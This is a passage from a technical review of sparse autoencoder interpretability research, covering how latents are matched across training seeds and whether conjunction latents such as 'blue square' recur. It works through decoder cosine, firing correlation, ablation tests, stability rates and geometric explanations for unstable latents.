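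Comparing when latents fire gives information that comparing their directions does not. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can vary independently. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Direction and firing can also differ in trained SAEs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) matched latents to the known features of a toy model, requiring a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when the feature was present, and in a degraded one 17 of 22 never did. This was partly because the matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so a latent could match a feature pointing the opposite way. Even so, the result shows that a stricter cosine threshold is not enough on its own.

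For ordinary latents, the two kinds of evidence usually agree. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of latents that had matched across seeds at 0.7 and found a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03. Most matches at this threshold therefore seem to be the same latent, though the median could still be this high if a minority of conjunctions had matched their components instead.

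The correlation for a conjunction is easy to calculate. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely colours and $n$ equally likely shapes, chosen independently. "Blue" is then on for a share $p = 1/n$ of objects and "blue square" for a share $q = 1/n^2$. Since "blue" is on whenever "blue square" is, the correlation between the two on/off patterns is

$$r = \frac{q - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

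The correlation between the two latents' firing is 0.5 for three colours and three shapes, and 0.30 for ten of each. The decoder cosine stays at 0.707 as the number of colours and shapes grows, so firing correlation becomes better than decoder cosine at distinguishing the two latents.

Correlation separates "blue" from "blue square" poorly when most blue things are square. If "blue" is rare, $r$ is close to the square root of the share of blue things that are square, so a share of 81% gives a correlation of about 0.9. Lim and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.5 as an extra check, and "blue" and "blue square" would just pass it with three colours and three shapes. The choice of text also matters, because the two latents fire on the same tokens if everything blue in the text is square.

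Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's activity among the latents of the other dictionary so that the firing patterns agree as well as possible overall, rather than seeking a single partner for each latent. In one pair of SAEs for a small story-writing model, a latent in each responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's activity went to the second, but that made up only about 55% of the second latent's total. One would expect this imbalance when one latent covers part of what another covers, and a yes-or-no rule would hide it.

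### Masked cosine similarity

Masked cosine similarity is a measure for finding such part-and-whole relations. According to Bussmann and colleagues, the original version, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, computes the cosine between the activations of latents A and B twice, first on the tokens where A is active and then on the tokens where B is active, and keeps the larger value.

If the "blue" and "blue square" latents each activate at a constant strength, their cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the blue tokens and 1 on the blue-square tokens, so the final score is 1. The measure is therefore good for detecting that a latent has split, but unsuitable for testing whether two latents are the same.

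Bussmann and colleagues use a directed version to trace how latents divide as dictionaries grow. They use only the cosine over the tokens where the latent from the larger dictionary is active, multiply it by the ratio of the two latents' maximum activations, and require a score of at least 0.6. A conjunction can have two parents under this rule, since "blue square" scores highly with both "blue" and "square". To keep their diagrams readable, they attach each latent only to the parent with the higher score, so a "blue square" latent could appear in the tree only as a subtype of "blue".

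The table below compares the measures on four pairs, assuming that components are perpendicular, properties are equally likely and, for the masked cosine, strengths are constant. Only the second pair involves size, and there are as many sizes as colours.

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Masked cosine | Firing correlation, 3 of each | Firing correlation, 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" and "blue square" | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
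| "blue square" and "large blue square" | 0.82 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| "blue or square" and "blue square" | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| "blue circle" and "blue square" | 0.50 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.01 |

A decoder threshold of 0.7 accepts the first three pairs, none of which is a true match. A firing-correlation threshold of 0.7 would reject all four.

### Comparing what latents do

Two latents might also count as the same if removing either one has the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and matched their latents with the Hungarian algorithm. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model, then did the same for its partner alone. A pair passed if the squared difference between the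 two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. In these settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above the usual threshold of 0.7, but in one setting 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict which pairs passed, the best decoder threshold was 0.96.

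Li also gives a cheaper version that compares the two contributions at the layer itself, without running the rest of the model. The error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ (here not a correlation) is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. An error of at most 0.25 predicts a pass. This prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, against 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine thresholds.

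For "blue" and "blue square", $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$, $\rho = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $r = \sqrt{2/n}$. The last two terms cancel, so the error is exactly 1 for every $n$, the same as if nothing were removed. The "blue square" latent is therefore no better as a stand-in for "blue" than having no match, even though it passes the 0.7 threshold.

Agreement at the layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output. One of Li's pairs had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45 on a fresh set of images. Li's results come from vision models, and some of the SAEs had hundreds of latents active at once, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models.

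Substitution is the other functional check. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, matched latents between layers of a language model, replaced each target latent with its match, and measured the model's prediction loss. The loss barely distinguished good matches from poor ones. For two neighbouring layers of GPT-2, a language model judged 68% of the matches from their best method to have similar meanings, against 9% for the weakest, but the loss was 3.775 for the best method and 3.785 for the weakest. A test on total loss could easily miss the difference between "blue" and "blue square". Li's test is more sensitive because it compares the effects of each pair directly.

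### What a rule for conjunctions should require

A matching rule for conjunctions should start with a decoder cosine well above 0.707. With a threshold of 0.9, an equal mixture of two components would not match either component, and "blue square" would not match "large blue square". However, "blue" would still match a mixture in which "square" has less than about half the weight of "blue". If a candidate match falls below 0.9, as the pair of percentage-sign latents does, one can check whether the candidate latent's direction has a substantial cosine with each component separately. A plain "blue" latent would fail that check because its cosine with "square" is about zero.

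The rule should then test whether the latent fires on four kinds of token: those with both components, only the first, only the second, and neither. A match for "blue square" fires on most blue squares but not on blue circles or red squares. This test rules out latents for "blue", "square" and "blue or square" however common each combination is, which a single correlation cannot do. The test requires text in which the components often occur apart, and researchers may have to write that text themselves.

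For pairs that pass, Li's layer error can be used to check, with little compute, that the two latents contribute nearly the same thing. An ablation through the rest of the model can then confirm the most important cases. The rule also needs a better control than a randomly rotated dictionary, which contains no components for a conjunction to match by mistake. Testing the rule on a dictionary known to contain "blue" and "square" but not "blue square" would show how often it finds a conjunction that isn't there.

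## Do dictionaries trained from different seeds learn the same latents?

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed share many latents but rarely all of them. In most published results, the shared fraction is between 30% and 94%, depending on the SAE's design, its width and the matching rule. The latents that recur tend to fire often and have clear meanings. Nobody has counted how many of them are conjunctions, so the evidence about conjunctions comes from a few examples and from inference from the general pattern.

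### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the outputs of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under a strict rule that requires both the encoder and the decoder to match.

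They then trained seven more SAEs, making nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share falls slowly as the number of seeds grows, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents might have no counterpart however many seeds are used. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two SAEs of 131,000 latents each had only 30% of their latents in common.

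Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on GPT-2, and found a higher average reappearance probability of about 0.75. We should therefore expect to find about 75% of one SAE's latents in another, which we can compare with the 42%. The two studies used different models and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. One-to-one and many-to-one matching give nearly the same results in practice, so any effect of the stricter rule behind the 42% probably comes from its encoder condition.

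Many of the GPT-2 latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average doesn't show this split, and a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.75 is not typical of the dictionary.

In all these experiments the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues suspect makes their latents easier to match. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, normally let the seed change both the starting weights and the order of the training batches. Across ten language models, their TopK SAEs still shared between 44% and 68% of their latents when matched by decoder alone. So a common data order can't be the only reason latents recur, though nobody has measured how much it adds.

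The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that often fewer than 50% of latents stay the same across seeds. This is fair for large TopK dictionaries under a strict matching rule, but too low for many small ones.

### Width, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had a larger $k$, and more when they were trained for longer. The overlap was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

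Peng and colleagues found the same effect of width in SAEs trained on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one list of numbers. SAEs trained from two seeds shared 92% of their latents at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice the $k$ of the others, so width may not explain the whole drop.

Widening a dictionary doesn't always reduce agreement between seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents in layer 4 of a Pythia model, the share of stable latents (found in nearly every run) rose from 42% to 63%. In layer 7 of the same model, it fell from 51% to 32%, and the share of unstable latents (found in almost none) rose from 6% to 47%. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share hardly changed. It's therefore risky to use the effect of widening in one layer to predict its effect in another.

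The effect of $k$ is more consistent. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of $k$ on the smallest Pythia model, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most of the latents at $k = 256$ had stopped firing, but only about 16% of those that still fired were stable.

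When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Undertraining therefore explains some of the disagreement between seeds, but probably not the last 8%.

### Why one comparison found 94%

Before these results, Leask and colleagues had reported that 94% of latents match between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs being mostly smaller and using a ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Leask and colleagues also used a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions and let several latents in one SAE match the same latent in the other.

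The design seems to matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 with the same width and the same decoder-only rule:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 62% |
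| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 50% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once. Small differences between rows probably mean little, because the same researchers report 45% stable, rather than 52%, in a separate comparison for TopK in the same layer at the same width. The difference between ReLU and TopK is much larger than this 7-point gap. The ReLU figures are also consistent with the 94%, because if 81% of latents reappear in at least 95% of runs and only 0.3% in at most 5%, the average reappearance probability must be between 0.78 and 0.99.

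The stable ReLU dictionaries reconstruct the activations less well. At an L0 of about 64, the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE 10.8%. But poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain the ReLU dictionaries' stability. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explain almost the same share of the variance, and a larger share of the ReLU SAE's latents is still stable, 76% against 62%. The ReLU SAE needs nearly three times as many active latents to explain that much variance.

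### An average score that ranks the designs differently

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds as routinely as they report reconstruction error. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It pairs the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute cosines:

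$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A}\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary size and $\pi$ is the pairing. The score uses no threshold for counting a match, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match.

Song and colleagues obtained a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and concluded that high consistency is attainable. They chose each design's settings to maximize the score, so 0.80 is closer to the best one can expect than to a typical value. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

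TopK and BatchTopK scored higher than the standard ReLU design, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found. One likely reason is that the score gives every latent equal weight. The ReLU SAE had many latents that almost never fired, and these matched poorly and lowered the average. Tuning may also matter, because each design ran at the sparsity that suited its score instead of at a common L0. So the ReLU SAEs in the table above are more stable, but one with many nearly dead latents may not be.

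Song and colleagues also tested the score on artificial data, where they knew the true features. When the dictionary had 160 latents for 80 features, it recovered the features almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 against the truth, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other because several arrangements of the spare latents worked equally well. So a latent can fail to recur even when the dictionary as a whole has found the right features. When the dictionary had 80 latents for 800 features, both scores fell, to 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs.

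Song and colleagues found that the two scores rose and fell together across their tests, and they treat agreement between runs as a stand-in for correctness. But they drew the active features at random, so no pair occurred together more often than any other. The tests therefore left out the correlations that make a conjunction latent useful to an SAE, and they can't show whether agreement still indicates correctness when the data push every run toward the same wrong latent.

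### Which latents recur

Latents that fire often are more likely to recur. In the Pythia SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, matched latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. The average was 0.74 for latents that fired up to 54 times per million, 0.84 for those that fired up to about 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents. Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship. Their rarest latents had no counterpart, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent found in all nine SAEs. Frequency alone is a weak predictor. When Lim and colleagues used it to tell stable latents from unstable ones, it scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

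Recurring latents also have clearer meanings on average. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each latent and tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. The more SAEs shared a latent, the better its description predicted this. But many latents that appeared in only one SAE also had good descriptions, so a clear meaning is poor evidence that a latent will recur.

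Gerasimov and colleagues found from the descriptions that the unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". The stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to", reflexive pronouns, and words about peace and calm. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

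An unstable latent may still correspond to something real. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAEs for a model of protein structure, where biologists have already annotated many of the relevant properties. For each known property, the researchers picked the latent that detected it best. More accurate latents recurred more reliably (correlation 0.51). The latents for amino acid identity were very accurate, with an average F1 of 0.84 (1 is perfect), but they recurred across seeds only 56% of the time. Amino acids are the basic units of a protein, so the model very probably represents them, yet a single retraining would have missed many of these latents.

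### Do the missing latents matter?

If the latents that fail to recur contributed little, a researcher could largely ignore them. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off, or masked, a random set of stable latents and compared the damage with that from masking four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable latents to compensate for firing rates, since stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. This overcompensates, because four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent.

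Even so, masking the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction and raised the model's prediction error only modestly. Masking a much smaller number of stable latents worsened both much more.

In a second experiment that supports the same conclusion, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, used them to build new SAEs, and trained these briefly. An SAE built from the most reproducible latents soon reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

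Delisle and Tan found an exception among the latents that most affect a model's predictions. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction error rose when they removed each one. In five of their ten models, including GPT-2, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

This happens because a few activation values in these models are so large that a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different groups of latents, and each seed leads to a different group. Within a group, the latents' other components cancel out, so removing one latent leaves the rest uncancelled and does a lot of damage, even if that latent means nothing by itself.

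These latents make up about 1% of the dictionary, so they can make up most of a top 50 but have little effect on a comparison of random samples. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, which agrees with the masking test. When they removed the dominant direction before training, the share of the top 50 with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but agreement across the whole dictionary stayed about the same. The problem therefore explains why the highest-ranked latents fail to recur, but not most of the disagreement between seeds.

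Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 also fixed the instability across seeds. It raised the matched share of the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. At least for these latents, then, stability doesn't require worse reconstruction. Among ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share was at least 95% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared.

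This is a reason to interpret ablations of conjunction latents carefully. A large effect on the model's output doesn't establish that the model uses the latent as a unit, and in the affected models it may indicate that the latent belongs to one of these groups.

### What the rates imply for conjunctions

None of these studies sorted latents into conjunctions and components, but some published descriptions fit one of the two categories. Paulo and Belrose list three latents that have good descriptions but no counterpart in a second SAE. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, another on "the" and similar words in legal and licensing text, and the third on abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations. All three combine a kind of word with a kind of document, much like "the" in physics. The two latents in the list that do have counterparts respond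 to simpler properties: percentage signs and adverbs of frequency such as "often".

That is suggestive, but the five latents were chosen to illustrate a contrast, so they aren't a representative sample. Other conjunctions evidently recur. One of the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues list fires on "no longer" and similar phrases. "Longer" often occurs without "no" before it, and "no" often comes before other words, so if the latent fires only on the phrase, it is a conjunction of two separable properties. There may be many latents like it, since nearly a third of the descriptions of stable latents mention a phrase. Their recurrence is compatible with both explanations of a conjunction latent, because it is useful for a model to treat "no longer" as a unit and for an SAE to use one latent for two words that so often occur together.

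Even if conjunctions recurred less often than their components, frequency alone might explain the difference. A conjunction can't occur more often than either of its components and usually occurs much less often. If "blue" occurs 600 times per million tokens and one blue thing in twenty is square, "blue square" occurs 30 times per million. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents at those frequencies had average cosines of 0.84 and 0.74. A fair test would compare conjunction latents with single-property latents that fire equally often.

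The scores may also overstate how often conjunctions recur. A "blue square" latent passes the usual decoder threshold even if the other dictionary has only "blue", and such mismatches barely lower PW-MCC. If a tenth of the latents in one dictionary were conjunctions, each paired with one of its components in the other, and all other latents matched perfectly, PW-MCC would still be 0.97.

Some of the settings that increase agreement between seeds also encourage SAEs to mix features. An L1 penalty directly rewards an SAE for merging two features that often occur together, and the ReLU SAEs that use one have the most stable latents in the table above. Lowering $k$ also raises stability, but an L0 that is too low pushes an SAE towards mixtures of correlated features. Paulo and Belrose observe that absorption increases with lower $k$ and longer training, both of which also increase the overlap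 between seeds. They infer that absorption is not the main reason that seeds disagree. But it also follows that two dictionaries can agree more closely while both contain more absorption, including the kind that a "blue square" latent causes.

A new seed leaves the training text and its correlations unchanged. Peng and colleagues also changed the text, training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of datasets, some with no datasets in common. Between any two mixtures, 26% to 59% of latents had a match, and most of the matched latents fired often on both mixtures. This is a harder test for a conjunction latent than a new seed, provided its two components occur together much more often in one mixture than in the other. Peng and colleagues did not measure that difference for individual latents, so we can't tell from their result how many conjunction latents recurred when the text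 changed.

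## Why do some latents fail to reappear?

A latent can fail to reappear because one of the runs did not reach the best dictionary available, or because several dictionaries are about equally good and the seed determines which one a run learns. More data or a better SAE should make the learned dictionaries more similar in the first case, but will not help much in the second.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) explain that runs with the same objective will converge on the same latents if they see enough data, training reaches the optimum, and there is only one optimum, apart from the order of the latents. To measure the effect of data, they compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens had strict matches for 2% of its latents, and one trained on 50 million had them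 for 29%, even though the second preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Short training can therefore cause a lot of disagreement. But in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens, so those latents need another explanation.

The encoder can also keep latents from reappearing. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on artificial activations built from 4,096 random directions. Matched latents from two TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.61. Letting latents take negative strengths raised this to 0.94, and adding both an encoder that refines its code over several steps and a penalty on overlapping directions raised it to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the full set of changes improved reconstruction but left the average cosine at 0.80, against 0.81 for plain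 TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. Real activations may also lack the single best dictionary that the artificial ones had by construction.

### Different axes for the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many latents are unstable because different sets of latents can represent the same information. Similarly, a position on a map can be described by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west. If nothing in the data favours one set of latents, the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns. A latent from one run then has no counterpart in another run, although the other run represents everything the latent did.

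Their evidence starts with a measure of how many dimensions a set of latents occupies. Put the decoder directions side by side in a matrix, compute its singular values, and divide each by their total to get shares $p_i$. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

which equals $r$ when the directions spread evenly over $r$ perpendicular axes. The GPT-2 activations have 768 dimensions. For equal-sized samples of latents, the effective rank was 0.65 of this number for latents found in at most 5% of other runs and 0.59 for those found in at most 1%. For stable latents it was about 0.80. The unstable latents thus occupy some 450 to 500 dimensions and the stable ones about 620.

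Unstable latents also occupy much the same region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one run's unstable latents accounted for those of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It did about as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on how strictly they defined "unstable".

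Still, the transfer shows only that unstable latents from different runs share a broad region of 450 dimensions, not that a particular missing latent is a mixture of a few latents in the other run. A more direct test would measure how well a few latents from another run can reconstruct one unstable latent's direction.

To check that the mechanism could work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly. The reconstruction errors still contained information about these 20 features. The researchers partly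 recovered the true directions by taking activations in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracting everything else the SAE had reconstructed, and clustering what remained. This required knowing the number of directions, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction.

The plane is an odd example, because SAEs that merely chose different axes within it should still have matched on nearly all their latents. A cosine above 0.7 counts as a match, which allows directions to be up to about 45.6° apart, so four latents spread evenly around a plane include a match for every direction in it. The rate was 0.25, so probably many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, or each run placed very few latents in it. The explanation works better for the 450-dimensional region found in GPT-2. Random directions there have cosines with a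 standard deviation of about 0.047, so choosing new axes would leave almost no matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues present their results as evidence for one mechanism and don't claim it produces every unstable latent. They also note that which latents count as unstable depends on the matching threshold and the cut-off for reappearance.

### Properties that vary along a curve

Some properties have no natural set of axes because they vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colours along curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation along such a curve, say from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

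An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that span the space around it and are active together, or tile it with many latents that each respond to one stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fell in between, using more latents than the manifold's dimensions required. Among latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many such arrangements describe the same manifold equally well, so different seeds should be expected to find different ones. This claim about seeds is an inference from the geometry, while their experiments examine how SAEs divide a manifold.

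The simplest case is a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around one. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc and the loss was slightly lower. Eight evenly spaced latents can be rotated by any angle without changing the loss, so the boundaries between the arcs are arbitrary. But each latent in one run is still within 22.5° of one in another, a cosine of at least 0.92, so all eight would pass the usual test for stability. Matches start to fail when a manifold bends through three or more dimensions. For example, if one run has six latents along the positive and negative axes of a three-dimensional space, a latent along the diagonal in another run has a cosine of only 0.58 with the closest of them.

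This means that the "blue" in a "blue square" latent may have no fixed boundary. If one run divides the colours between blue and teal and another divides them in the middle of teal, their "blue square" latents will differ. A conjunction with a continuous component can therefore be unstable even if the model combines colour with shape.

### Latents in crowded regions recur more

Lim and colleagues found that latents were less stable where fewer of them point in similar directions, the opposite of what they had expected. If instability came from freedom to choose axes, we would expect more of it where many latents point in similar directions. Sparse coding theory also suggests this, since Nelson and colleagues list strong similarity between dictionary directions as a known obstacle to a unique solution.

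They wanted to predict from a single training run which latents would recur. For each latent in their Pythia-70M SAEs, which have 8,192 latents each, they computed neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten closest directions in the same dictionary. They added five other statistics: how often the latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the size of its encoder weights, and its encoder offset. They then trained a logistic regression to separate stable latents, which matched in both other runs, from unstable ones, which matched in neither. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one.

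| Statistics used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Mean strength when active | 0.780 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| All six | 0.869 |

Crowded latents were more stable. The classifier doesn't depend on crowding alone, since removing it lowers the score by only 0.032, slightly less than removing mean strength does. The task is somewhat easier than real use, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in one run but not the other, and those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Still, the result held with more seeds and in other models. With five seeds instead of three, the score for crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.83 scored by a classifier trained on Pythia-410M itself. In GPT-2, crowding was again the best single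 predictor, but its score was lower, at 0.698.

A crowded latent has more chances to match something by accident, so Lim and colleagues ran two checks. When they randomly rotated the other dictionary, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance (0.501). They also measured how closely the firing of matched latents correlated, and found a median of 0.90 overall, 0.95 among the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 among the most isolated. The matches in crowded regions therefore look like the same latent rather than a nearby one.

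That agreement covers only latents that had a match. Nelson and colleagues found much less agreement across all paired latents in two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, where only about 40% of the latents active on an input in either SAE were active in both. They also proved that some dictionaries allow several equally accurate codes, so two runs can share every direction and still activate different latents.

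### Do the two findings conflict?

Unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones but are less crowded. Both can be true because effective rank measures the spread of a whole set, while crowding measures how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours. In GPT-2, about 1,600 of the 16,384 latents are unstable. If 1,600 directions were scattered at random through 450 dimensions, each would have an average cosine of about 0.13 with its ten nearest neighbours. The figure is also about 0.13 for 16,384 random directions in all 768 dimensions. Confining the unstable latents to fewer dimensions therefore hardly crowds them. Stable latents can be crowded and still cover most of the space if they form many tight clusters.

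Lim and colleagues reject the subspace account as an explanation for their result. On that account, every run covers a crowded region with some set of directions, so one of them may land within the threshold of any given latent. They argue that an arbitrary neighbour wouldn't fire on the same tokens. Their check is good evidence about latents that recur, but the subspace account is mainly about latents that don't, so their result and the account can both be right.

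The crowding result does rule out the idea that similar directions are interchangeable. The arrangement of activations within a region may be a better guide. Dorrell analysed what happens to an SAE with an L1 penalty when latents are plentiful. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent pointing straight at that input could rebuild it with a smaller penalty. The best very wide dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray, a direction along which activations lie at varying strengths. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. The data fix those four directions, whereas the eight latents around a circle can rotate freely, although both datasets lie in a plane.

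On this reading, a crowded region is stable when its activations fall on distinct rays, and unstable when they fill the region evenly. This inference fits both findings, but neither study measured how activations were arranged around individual latents.

### A grid of conjunctions would be crowded

Conjunctions that share a component point in similar directions. With perpendicular components of length 1 for "blue", "square" and "circle",

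$$\frac{\mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}}+\mathbf{s}_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}}+\mathbf{s}_{\text{circle}}}{\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

In a full grid of $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, every conjunction has $2(n-1)$ neighbours at a cosine of 0.5. When $n$ is at least 6, all ten nearest neighbours are at least that close, so the crowding score is at least 0.5. Random directions in a dictionary like the one for Pythia-70M would score about 0.15. The component latents are perpendicular to one another, so their scores are not raised in this way. If the pattern that Lim and colleagues found applies here, the conjunction latents in a full grid should recur more reliably than an average latent.

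A grid of latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, could recur across runs even if the model represents only the individual colours and shapes. Suppose the text describes one object at a time, with $n$ possible colours and $n$ possible shapes, and the model adds a colour direction to a shape direction, always in the same proportion. The activations then lie on $n^2$ rays, one for each combination. By Dorrell's argument, a wide enough SAE with an L1 penalty does best with a latent on each ray. Every run that trains well would therefore find the same grid, and the matched latents would fire on the same tokens. The grid would pass both the direction test and the activation test even though the model has no feature for "blue square".

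This too is an inference, because nobody has reported training SAEs on such a grid from several seeds and measuring both crowding and recurrence. Dorrell's theory also assumes an L1 penalty, while the crowding result comes from TopK SAEs.

The subspace account applies to the same latents and can give the opposite prediction. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 conjunctions, but these span only 19 dimensions, so the grid is a low-dimensional block much like the one in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues. The 20 component latents span those 19 dimensions and one more. A run that learns the grid and a run that learns the components therefore represent nearly the same subspace with different directions. If the dictionary has room for only some of the combinations, and they are equally common, each run may add different ones, and those conjunctions will fail to recur. A grid artifact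 should therefore be more stable when the grid is complete than when it is partial.

Text that describes two objects at once would expose a grid built on components alone, because

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}$$

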